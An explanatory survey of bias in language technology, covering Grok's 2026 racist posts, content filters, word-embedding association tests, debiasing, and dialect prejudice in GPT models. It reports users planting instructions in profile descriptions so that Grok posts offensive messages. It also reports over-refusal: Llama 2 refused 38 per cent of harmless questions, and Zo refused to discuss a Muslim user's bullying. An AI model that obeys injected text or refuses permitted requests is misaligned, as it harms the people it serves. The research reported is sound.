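In March 2026, users on X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reports that Grok answered with racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. It also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died. Users' requests prompted these posts, whereas the operator's instructions had prompted Grok's offensive output in 2025. Members of Parliament questioned an X executive about the posts, many of which disappeared from the site. LBC found no announcement of any change to Grok's safeguards.

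The trick used on Tay has a modern form. In August 2026, IBTimes UK reported that users had exploited their own profile descriptions to make Grok post offensive messages. The message in the headline was about Musk, not a racial group. A language model receives instructions and other people's text as a single stream of words, so it can treat a sentence in a stranger's profile as an instruction.

### Filters and what they remove

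Developers can intervene before training by filtering the data, during training, or after the model has written its answer. A bot like Lee Luda can only choose replies from a database, so removing a message makes that reply impossible. When a model writes its own sentences, filtering its training data only makes abuse less likely, and usually also removes a lot of text that isn't abusive.

The best-known evidence concerns C4, a huge collection of web pages that Google researchers cleaned by deleting every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and slurs. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate each page's dialect, and found that the filter had deleted 42 per cent of pages in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many black Americans speak, 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, and 6 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Pages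 that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be deleted, and a fair number of those were neither sexual nor offensive. The filter ignored context, so it treated discussions of slurs like slurs, and words that a group uses about itself like insults. AAE was already rare in the collection, so models trained on the filtered pages had even fewer examples of language from a group they were likely to serve badly anyway.

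Filtering also removes examples of toxic text, which a developer may want the model to recognise. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained models on data with different amounts of toxic text removed. Models trained on more heavily filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it.

Blocking topics takes less work, and Microsoft relied on it heavily for Zo, which succeeded Tay in December 2016. Tay had already given prepared answers on a few subjects, such as Eric Garner, a black man whom New York police killed in 2014. Zo avoided whole topics. In 2018 the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin told Zo that she sometimes got bullied, and it replied with sympathy. When she said she got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. A rule meant to prevent insults to Muslims thus gave a Muslim user worse service than other users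 with the same problem. The blocks also did not always work. Vanian reports that Microsoft had to adjust Zo after it called the Koran "very violent".

Preference training is more flexible because it does not depend on matching words, but its typical drawback is that models refuse harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues asked several chatbots 250 harmless questions, many of which used alarming words innocently, such as how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38 per cent of them outright. It refused far fewer when the researchers removed those instructions, so an operator's prompt can make a model too cautious as well as abusive.

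Finally, a separate program, an output classifier, can check each answer before the user sees it. Because abuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can block many more harmless replies than abusive ones. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 100 are abusive, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 95 abusive replies and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the replies it blocks are abusive.

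Those mistakes affect writers of African American English (AAE) more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used collections of hand-labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. The labellers had marked AAE tweets as offensive more often, and the classifiers learned to do the same. A filter meant to catch prejudice can therefore learn it from its labels, as a hiring model can. When Sap's team told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, they marked fewer AAE tweets as offensive.

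### How much a polite chatbot proves

The defences are worthwhile despite these drawbacks, because a chatbot that stops producing racial abuse stops doing representational harm to the people who would have read it. But its good behaviour does not show that the underlying model can no longer produce such abuse. Grok is the clearest example. xAI blamed the failure on code that fed instructions to the model, and removed that code. Anyone who tested Grok under its usual instructions on 6 July was testing a system that would start praising Hitler a day or so later, after a change of only a few sentences.

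Testing more answers helps less than one might expect. If a model gives no abusive answer in $n$ independent trials, the true rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six models for *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). That is a little over 4,000 chats per model if divided evenly. A model that gave no abusive answers in 4,000 chats could still give as many as 750 in a million. This upper estimate applies only to conversations like those in the test. The ADL later found that leading chatbots were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post.

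The ADL's tests also measure only how well a model detects and counters hostile material, including material about Zionism, where people disagree about what counts as prejudice. In the January index, Anthropic's Claude came first and Grok came last of the six. A model can rebut slurs well and still rate a job applicant lower because of a name or dialect. Researchers have found this indirect prejudice in models that answer open questions about race politely. None of the defences described here would catch it, because a low score contains no offensive words to filter.

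## Stereotypes in word embeddings: measuring, tracing and removing them

Researchers have to look inside a system to find prejudice that never surfaces as an offensive word. They first did this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that much software of the 2010s used to represent words in tasks such as web search and reading CVs. The best known are word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, and GloVe, which a Stanford team published in 2014. Language models have since replaced both in most products. But an embedding is a table of numbers with one row per word, which makes it much easier to examine than a chatbot. Most of the later arguments about hidden bias began with embeddings.

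### From neighbouring words to vectors

Training GloVe starts with counting. A program goes through a large collection of text and records how often each word appears near each other word, within ten words of it, say. Training then looks for lists of numbers, or vectors, from which one could reconstruct those counts. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, write the quantity it minimises as

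$$J = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f(X_{ij})\,(w_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij})^2$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the count for words $i$ and $j$, $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $u_j$ is a second vector for word $j$ in its role as a neighbour. The numbers $b_i$ and $c_j$ allow for some words being common everywhere, and $f$ gives rare pairs less weight. Two words that keep the same company have similar rows of counts, so they end up with similar vectors even if they never occur together. "Doctor" and "physician" are like this. Word2vec learns by predicting neighbouring words and never builds the table of counts, but Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that one common version of it implicitly fits a very similar table.

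A word's vector depends on all the words that appear around it, so an embedding can pick up a stereotype that counts of individual phrases would miss. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times as frequent as "female nurse", since writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. Counting only these phrases would suggest that nurses are usually men. The embedding still places "nurse" closer to "female", because the other words around "nurse" resemble the words around "female".

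The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The length of the vectors makes no difference. A single cosine is hard to interpret, because most words have several senses and there is no clear standard for what a value such as 0.4 means. Researchers therefore compare averages over groups of words.

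### The association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the standard way of doing this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). Their Word Embedding Association Test adapts the Implicit Association Test, with cosines in place of reaction times. It needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, which are equal in size (flowers and insects, for example), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (pleasant and unpleasant words). For each target word $w$, the association score is the difference between two mean cosines:

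$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

A positive score means that the word is closer to $A$. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x, A, B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y, A, B)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

In an invented example with two-number vectors, "man" is (1, 0) and "woman" is (0, 1), and these are the only attribute words. The targets are two technical jobs and two jobs that people often associate with women.

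| Word | Vector | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| programmer | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| librarian | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The technical jobs average 0.44 and the others −0.44, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so the effect size is about 1.76 out of a maximum of 2.

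A permutation test then checks how easily chance could produce such a difference. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and calculates the difference each time. Four words can be divided in six ways, which here give differences of 0.88, 0.48, 0, 0, −0.48 and −0.88. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one, which here is one in six. The formula in the paper counts only strictly larger differences, which would make the p-value zero, but this hardly matters with long word lists. Four words are too few for a convincing result, but two sets of eight can be divided in 12,870 ways.

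### Flowers, names and careers

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded a GloVe embedding that was already widely used instead of training their own. Its makers had trained it on 840 billion words of web text, and it represents each of 2.2 million distinct terms with 300 numbers. The researchers also took their word lists from earlier psychological studies. Both choices left them little room to select words that would give the result they expected.

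They began with a harmless association. The targets were 25 flowers, such as "tulip" and "daffodil", and 25 insects, such as "maggot" and "wasp". The attributes were 25 pleasant words ("love", "sunrise") and 25 unpleasant ones ("filth", "vomit"). Flowers were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. With the same attributes, 32 names typical of white Americans were closer to the pleasant words than 32 names typical of black Americans. A third test compared eight men's names ("John", "Paul") and eight women's ("Amy", "Joan") with career words, such as "salary" and "office", and family words, such as "wedding" and "cousins". The table gives these results and two others, along with the effect sizes from the original studies of people and from a repeat with word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

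| Targets | Attributes | People | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| White names, black names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Men's names, women's names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

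The figures for people and embeddings are on different scales. A psychologist's effect size reflects variation in people's reaction times, while an embedding's reflects variation between words, so a score of 1.81 for the embedding and 0.72 for people does not mean web text is more than twice as stereotyped as people. The columns for the two embeddings are easier to compare. The gender results barely change, but the result for black and white names falls by more than half and the one for age disappears. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller collection of text, in which many of the names are rare.

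An effect size also describes only the difference between two groups. *ML-EAT* (2024), which breaks the test into its component cosines, found that old people's names in the GloVe embedding were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and that this gap was larger for young people's names. Reading the effect size of 1.21 as "old names are unpleasant" would therefore be wrong.

Caliskan and colleagues also ran the test on names from a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers resumes that differed only in the applicant's name. White-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to bring an interview, and in the embedding they were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) acknowledge in an earlier draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain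 human biases*, that they assumed closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an interview invitation. The test did not measure employers' decisions, so it is weaker evidence about hiring than it looks. It does show that the names carry different associations in web text, which may be one reason why employers treated the applicants differently.

In the published paper, Caliskan and colleagues also suggest that children may pick up some prejudices simply by learning a language, from the same patterns that GloVe counts. They propose this as a null hypothesis, to be ruled out before considering more elaborate explanations. The test can't settle it, because prejudiced people also write prejudiced text, and the correlation would look the same whether the prejudice or the text came first.

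### Jobs, stereotypes and a century of text

The method that detects prejudice about names in word embeddings also detects real patterns in society, such as the share of women in an occupation. Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women against the percentage of women among American workers in each job in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, such as "Kelly" and "Jesse", the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

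The gender associations of jobs in word embeddings seem to reflect what people think about jobs more closely than who does them. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared an embedding's gender scores for a list of occupations with the actual share of women in each, and with American online workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each with one sex. Taken separately, the actual shares accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the scores and the ratings for 66 per cent. When both went into the same regression, only the ratings mattered, though the two measures are similar enough that a regression can't separate their effects cleanly.

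Garg and colleagues used embeddings mainly to study history. They took nine, each trained on text from one decade of the twentieth century, and measured whether the words for occupations lay closer to words for men or to words for women. The scores were comparable over time, so a score of −0.05, slightly on the male side, corresponded to a workforce about 12 per cent female in any decade. On average, the words for occupations were closer to the words for men throughout, but this bias shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered more occupations.

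The adjectives most closely associated with women also changed. In 1910 they included "charming", "placid" and "delicate". By 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional", along with the less predictable "morbid" and "artificial". The sharpest change between decades came in the 1960s and 1970s, at the time of the women's movement. Garg and colleagues checked the later decades against surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated adjectives as masculine or feminine, and the ratings correlated with the scores.

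The method also makes simple mistakes. The occupation closest to white surnames was "smith", which is itself a white surname, so Garg and colleagues left it out of their regressions.

### Tracing a score to newspaper articles

If a stereotype comes from the text, it should be possible to say which text. The obvious way would be to delete one article, retrain the embedding and see how the score changes, but for an archive of more than a million articles this is hopeless. Brunet and colleagues found a shortcut. The table of counts for an archive is the sum of the tables for its articles, so deleting article $k$ just means subtracting its counts:

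$$\tilde{X} = X - X^{(k)}$$

They then used influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if some of its data were missing. Only the vectors of the words in the association test matter, so the program can estimate each article's contribution quickly.

They applied this to twenty years of the New York Times, where science words were closer to male terms and arts words to female terms, with an effect size of 1.14. To check their estimates, they deleted groups of articles and retrained the embedding. The estimates tracked the measured changes almost perfectly. Deleting the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the association, 0.07 per cent of the archive, reversed it. Deleting articles at random had no significant effect.

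Almost none of the influential articles they describe sound sexist. The ones that strengthened the association were mostly about the work of male scientists and engineers. They included the obituary of an astronomer at the US Naval Observatory and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. The articles that weakened it included interviews with female doctors and scientists and a report on the "glass ceiling" in astronomy. All of this reporting appears to be accurate, so a publisher who wanted to remove the stereotype from the archive would have to delete accurate articles, including obituaries.

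Astronomy keeps turning up because "astronomy" was the rarest word on the science list, as "hers" was on the female list, and a few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way. The score averages over the words on each list, so an article that shifts one of these two vectors affects the score far more than its content warrants. The reversal therefore depends partly on how the test works, and someone who wanted an embedding to pass could exploit the same weakness by editing a handful of documents.

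### Faults in the test

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that the association test systematically overestimates bias, partly because common words tend to have longer vectors and the cosine divides by length. Suppose "door" has a vector of length 1 and the same dot product, 0.6, with two attribute words whose vectors have lengths 1 and 1.5. The cosines are 0.6 and 0.4, so the test associates "door" with the rarer word only because of the difference in length. This is a small problem for tests of gender, because "man" and "woman", like most such pairs, are about equally common. But the results on black and white names depend on lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which may differ in frequency.

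Ethayarajh and colleagues also object to the effect size. Because it divides by the spread of the scores, it stays the same if every score shrinks a hundredfold. With only one target word on each side, it is always 2 or −2. When they compared "dog" with "cat", using "womanly" and "manly" as the attributes, the scores differed by only 0.001, but the effect size was the maximum. They could also get almost any answer they wanted by changing the attributes. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man".

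They report both of these contradictory results as highly significant, with p-values of zero, but that part of the demonstration isn't fair. Two words can be divided in only two ways, and the p-value is zero only because the formula leaves out ties. Caliskan and colleagues used at least eight words on each side in their tests of names and gender, and they did not choose the words themselves. Their result for names also held when *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with larger lists from a psychological dictionary. White names were again more closely associated with pleasant words, although men's and women's names did not clearly differ.

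Researchers who rely on word lists may find only the prejudices they think to test for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who would never think to test Indian surnames for caste bias. The paper's method generates tests automatically from an embedding and a list of names, and crowd workers confirmed that most of the associations it found matched human stereotypes.

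### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues had meanwhile tried to remove the stereotypes. Embeddings had become famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "woman", the nearest word to the result, excluding the three input words, is "queen". This works because the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen". This suggests that the embedding has a gender direction, and that one can measure how far any word lies along it.

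To estimate the direction, they subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They then used principal component analysis to find the single direction $g$ that best fits the differences. Words like "receptionist" lay to one side, although only words with a gendered meaning, like "queen", should. The occupations furthest towards "she" included homemaker, nurse and librarian, and those furthest towards "he" included maestro, philosopher and captain. Across all the occupations listed, the positions agreed moderately well with crowd workers' judgements of which jobs are stereotypically male or female (a rank correlation of 0.51).

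The removal itself is simple geometry. For every word $w$ that should be neutral, one subtracts the part that lies along $g$ and rescales the rest to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

In the invented example, the gender direction runs from "woman" to "man". Removing it changes "engineer" from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.62, 0.62) before rescaling, which is equally close to "woman" and "man". After rescaling, all four jobs, including "nurse", have the same vector, because a two-number vector has only one direction left once the gender direction is removed. A real vector still has 299 other directions in which engineers and nurses can differ.

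A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differ only in gender, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. The researchers also had to decide which words should keep their gender. They picked 218 by hand, including "queen" and "brother", and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449.

To test the removal, they had a program generate pairs of words that were related in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten crowd workers whether each pair reflected a stereotype. At least half the workers said yes for 29 of the 150 best pairs from the original embedding (19 per cent), including "sewing" and "carpentry", and "nurse" and "surgeon". After the removal, the figure was 6 per cent. The new embedding did as well as the old one on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

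### The trouble with analogies

The analogy in the paper's title, "man" is to "computer programmer" as "woman" is to "homemaker", became the best-known example of bias in language software, but it is also one of the least reliable. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) explain in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the usual analogy programs cannot return any word used in the question. If the question is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the program cannot return "doctor", even if that is by far the closest word. When Nissim and her colleagues removed this rule, the standard method returned "doctor" for that question and "computer programmer" for the famous example.

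Without the rule that excludes the words in the question from the possible answers, the standard method's accuracy on a general test of analogies fell from 74 to 21 per cent, and "man is to king as woman is to" produced "king". The step from "man" to "woman" is often so short that the word nearest the result is the one the arithmetic started from. The celebrated answer "queen" and the notorious "homemaker" therefore both depend on the rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion in an appendix, but few people who repeated the example knew about it.

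Researchers can also read their own expectations into analogies. Nissim and colleagues describe an early version of a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and others, which reported that "black" is to "criminal" as "caucasian" is to "police". Manzini's team had accidentally entered the question backwards, so the embedding had paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". They had still found an answer that fitted the stereotype by looking down the list of possible answers.

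Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human prejudice. The rest of the evidence in the 2016 paper holds up better than the analogy in its title. The ranking of occupations does not involve analogies. The objection also applies less to the 150 generated pairs, because nobody chose the questions, although the program still had to return two different words.

### What removal leaves behind

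Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether words' old gender associations were still recoverable after the removal. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "queen" that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard program to sort the same words' vectors from the "debiased" embedding into two clusters by similarity, without using gender labels. The clusters matched the old division for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original embedding and about 50 per cent expected from random sorting.

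Subtracting the gender direction leaves "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had also been closer to "she". The subtraction shifts all these words in a similar way, so the distances between them hardly change. The new embedding did as well as the old one on the standard tests partly because so little had changed.

In another experiment, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words and had it guess, from debiased vectors, the gender association that 4,000 others had before debiasing. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time. A program that learns from biased hiring records to prefer some "male" words on a resume could extend the preference in the same way to words that were not in those records, as Amazon's models might have done after the company neutralised the terms it knew about. Gonen and Goldberg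 also tested a rival method, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had designed to confine gender to a single number in each vector during training. With that number removed, the classifier was right 96.5 per cent of the time.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this problem and called it indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both words leaned female. After the removal, "receptionist" moved down the list of softball-like jobs. But they had only a few such examples and no general measurement.

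Ethayarajh and colleagues explain how the removal can work as intended and still leave so much bias behind. They prove that, under certain conditions, subtracting the differences between chosen pairs of words is equivalent to training on text in which every other word is equally associated with both members of each pair. The proof covers only those pairs, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not guarantee anything about "policeman" and "policewoman", or about "softball". The proof also does not quite apply to the 2016 method, which rescaled the vectors beforehand and removed one summary direction, whereas the proof requires removing the difference for every pair.

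The same team used the gender direction to test whether training adds bias. They compared how gendered each word was in the vectors with how gendered it was in the training text. For most words, word2vec made no difference on average, but it exaggerated the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse", just as the photograph-labelling software exaggerated the link between women and cooking.

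### Change the representation or govern its use

Caliskan and colleagues objected to removing bias from embeddings at all, before anyone had shown how incomplete the removal was. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language*, a blog post about the 2016 draft, Narayanan argues that "bias is meaning", where bias is any learned association, good or bad. Such associations include that flowers are pleasant, that most nurses are women, and that some names sound better to some people than others. Training doesn't separate the facts from the prejudices, so removing associations from the representation also removes knowledge.

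The draft adds that the same association can be harmful in one task and necessary in another. A program that judges job applicants should not link engineering with men, but a historian measuring that link in old job advertisements needs a program that does. Ideas of what counts as prejudice also differ between societies and change over time. The draft points out that people can know a stereotype and decide not to act on it. It proposes that software should likewise learn the associations and have a separate component that governs how it uses them.

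The natural-language researcher Hal Daumé questioned the slogan in a comment under the post. Being male may correlate with being a doctor, he wrote, but it is not part of what "doctor" means. If meaning includes every correlation, then "bias is meaning" is true by definition and shows nothing. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is exactly the expectations people have about its use, but conceded that it might be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning". The 2017 paper omits the slogan and drops the word "necessarily" from its title. It still recommends dealing with prejudice by spelling out acceptable behaviour.

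Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that a biased embedding may hold useful statistics for special purposes, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality because software can amplify bias. They give the example of a web search for a computer science student at a university where the students' pages are nearly identical except for the names. If the embedding places "John" closer to "computer programmer" than it places "Mary", the search engine ranks John's page above Mary's, which makes women in the field a little harder to find. They respond to the objection that people should fix society and leave the embedding alone by arguing that less biased software might help in a small way and should at least not make things worse.

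Daumé is right about the slogan, but the argument only needs the observation that the algorithm can't distinguish useful associations from harmful ones, which the results on occupations support. Gonen and Goldberg's experiments also weaken the case for removal, since a developer who removes the gender direction loses some information and still can't assume that the result is neutral. When a system makes decisions about people, it is safer to check those decisions. The case for Bolukbasi and colleagues' approach is that developers download embeddings and build them into products without checking anything, and a better default would reach those products too. The alternative, a separate component that governs behaviour, was only a proposal for research in 2016, as the draft acknowledges.

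### From associations to decisions

These results matter more if a high score on the association test predicts unfair treatment by the software that uses the embedding. Machine translation provides only indirect evidence that it does. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and at the time Google Translate turned a pair of Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried their 50 occupations and found that each word's gender association in the embedding predicted the English pronoun almost perfectly. But the translator was a different system and had probably learned the same associations separately from similar text, so the match does not show that changing the embedding would have changed the translations.

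*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested whether the bias measured in embeddings predicts how unfairly systems built on them behave. It compared hundreds of models trained on embeddings with different amounts of measured bias, using tasks such as detecting hate speech, and found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages. The paper notes that Caliskan and colleagues designed their test to show that a human bias also appears in text, and that later researchers turned it into a predictor of harm through "a somewhat muddy logical journey". An employer therefore learns little about whether a screening tool is fair from its embedding score, high or low.

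The test has lasted better as a tool for studying text. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applies it to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to web pages in 75. *Sexist textbooks* uses word2vec, along with simple counts, on 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. Simple counts wrongly record sentences like "he went to the doctor" as mentions of a male doctor. Removing the associations would defeat the purpose of this kind of work. As late as 2025, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* called the test arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in embeddings.

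Current language models still begin by turning each piece of text into a learned vector, but they then recalculate it many times based on the words around it. "Nurse" in a sentence about a hospital and "nurse" in a sentence about a grudge end up with different vectors, so there is no longer one fixed list of numbers for each word to test or correct. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) applies association tests to both embeddings and language models in several European languages. Most researchers now test language models more directly, by putting the words of the test into a prompt and examining what the model writes.

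## Hidden bias in language models that pass open tests

By 2024 the best language models were passing the standard tests for prejudice. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tried several of these tests on OpenAI's GPT-4. One consists of questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text, such as which of two unemployed people, one black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly said it lacked the information 98 per cent of the time. It also wrote about different social groups in much the same tone and treated them almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

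Open tests name a social group directly, so they can only detect overt bias. GPT-4 did much worse on indirect tests, which used dialect as a cue or disguised the question as a word-sorting task.

### The same message in two dialects

Linguists have long measured attitudes to dialects with the matched guise technique. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects, often from one speaker, and describe the speaker's character. Since the message is the same, any difference in the descriptions must come from the way of speaking. American listeners in these experiments attach racial stereotypes to speakers of African American English (AAE), even when nobody has told them the speaker's race.

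Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, turned this into a test for language models, which they call matched guise probing. It compares AAE with Standardized American English (SAE), the variety that American schools teach, in four steps:

1. Take a tweet in AAE and its translation into SAE. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".
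2. Put each version into an unfinished sentence about its author, such as "A person who says … tends to be". The sentence does not mention race.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each of 37 adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", as the next word.
4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions, and average the result over all the pairs.

In symbols, the score for an adjective $x$ is

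$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the sentence containing the AAE version of tweet $i$ and $s_i$ is the one containing the SAE version. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.006 after one AAE tweet and 0.004 after its translation. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.41. If a second pair shows no difference, its logarithm is 0 and the average is 0.20, which makes "lazy" about 22 per cent more probable after AAE. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't matter whether "lazy" is a common word in general.

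Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets paired with translations, and nine wordings of the unfinished sentence, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things, and an employer who screened applicants' posts would see those differences too. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2 in four sizes, RoBERTa in two, T5 in four, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through preference training.

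### Stereotypes from 1933

The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy studies. In 1933 Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave 100 college students a list of 84 adjectives and asked them to choose the five that best described each of several ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the study in 1951, 1969 and 2012, and the adjectives chosen for African Americans grew more favourable over time.

Hofmann and colleagues measured how highly each model ranked the top five adjectives from each year. A perfect match scores 1, and a random order scores 0.16 on average. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which gives more detail about individual models. GPT-4 is missing because OpenAI disclosed too few of its probabilities.

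| Model | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| T5 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

All four models matched the 1933 list best and the 2012 list worst. When the researchers replaced the tweets with the words "black" and "white", the top adjectives were more favourable in all five models. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" for black people, and "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" for AAE speakers.

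Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experimenters have recorded in people. That comparison is not quite fair, because the people in the Princeton studies were asked openly about African Americans, while the models received a disguised version of the question. By 2012, most of the people asked would have known which answers were socially acceptable. A fair comparison would require showing people the same tweets that the models received.

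The rankings also don't show how small the differences in probability are. The researchers measure the strength of the 1933 stereotypes by subtracting the average score of the other adjectives from the average score of the stereotyped ones. The figure for GPT-3.5 is 0.187, so switching from SAE to AAE makes the stereotyped adjectives about 20 per cent more probable relative to the rest. An adjective with a 1 per cent chance of coming next would then have about a 1.2 per cent chance.

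### Jobs, verdicts and death sentences

The same method works with occupations in place of adjectives. Out of 84 jobs, the models linked psychologist, professor and economist least with AAE. The jobs they linked most with AAE included cook, soldier and guard, as well as singer, musician and comedian. For all the models combined, jobs with a stronger link to AAE tended to have lower prestige in a national survey, and the link accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in prestige. But this result comes mostly from the older models. For GPT-3.5 the figure in the preprint is only 2 per cent, which could easily be due to chance, and the researchers could not calculate it for GPT-4.

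Hofmann and colleagues then set up imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The prompt described a person accused of a crime, quoted the tweet as the defendant's words, and ended with "He should be". They checked whether "convicted" or "acquitted" was more probable as the next word, after correcting for how probable each would be without the tweet. In a second set of trials, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between "life" and "death". The table gives the percentage of tweets that led to each outcome.

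| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All models | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

T5 has no conviction figures because its vocabulary lacks the two words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had lower conviction rates than the older models but the widest gaps between dialects, at 18 and 14.5 percentage points respectively.

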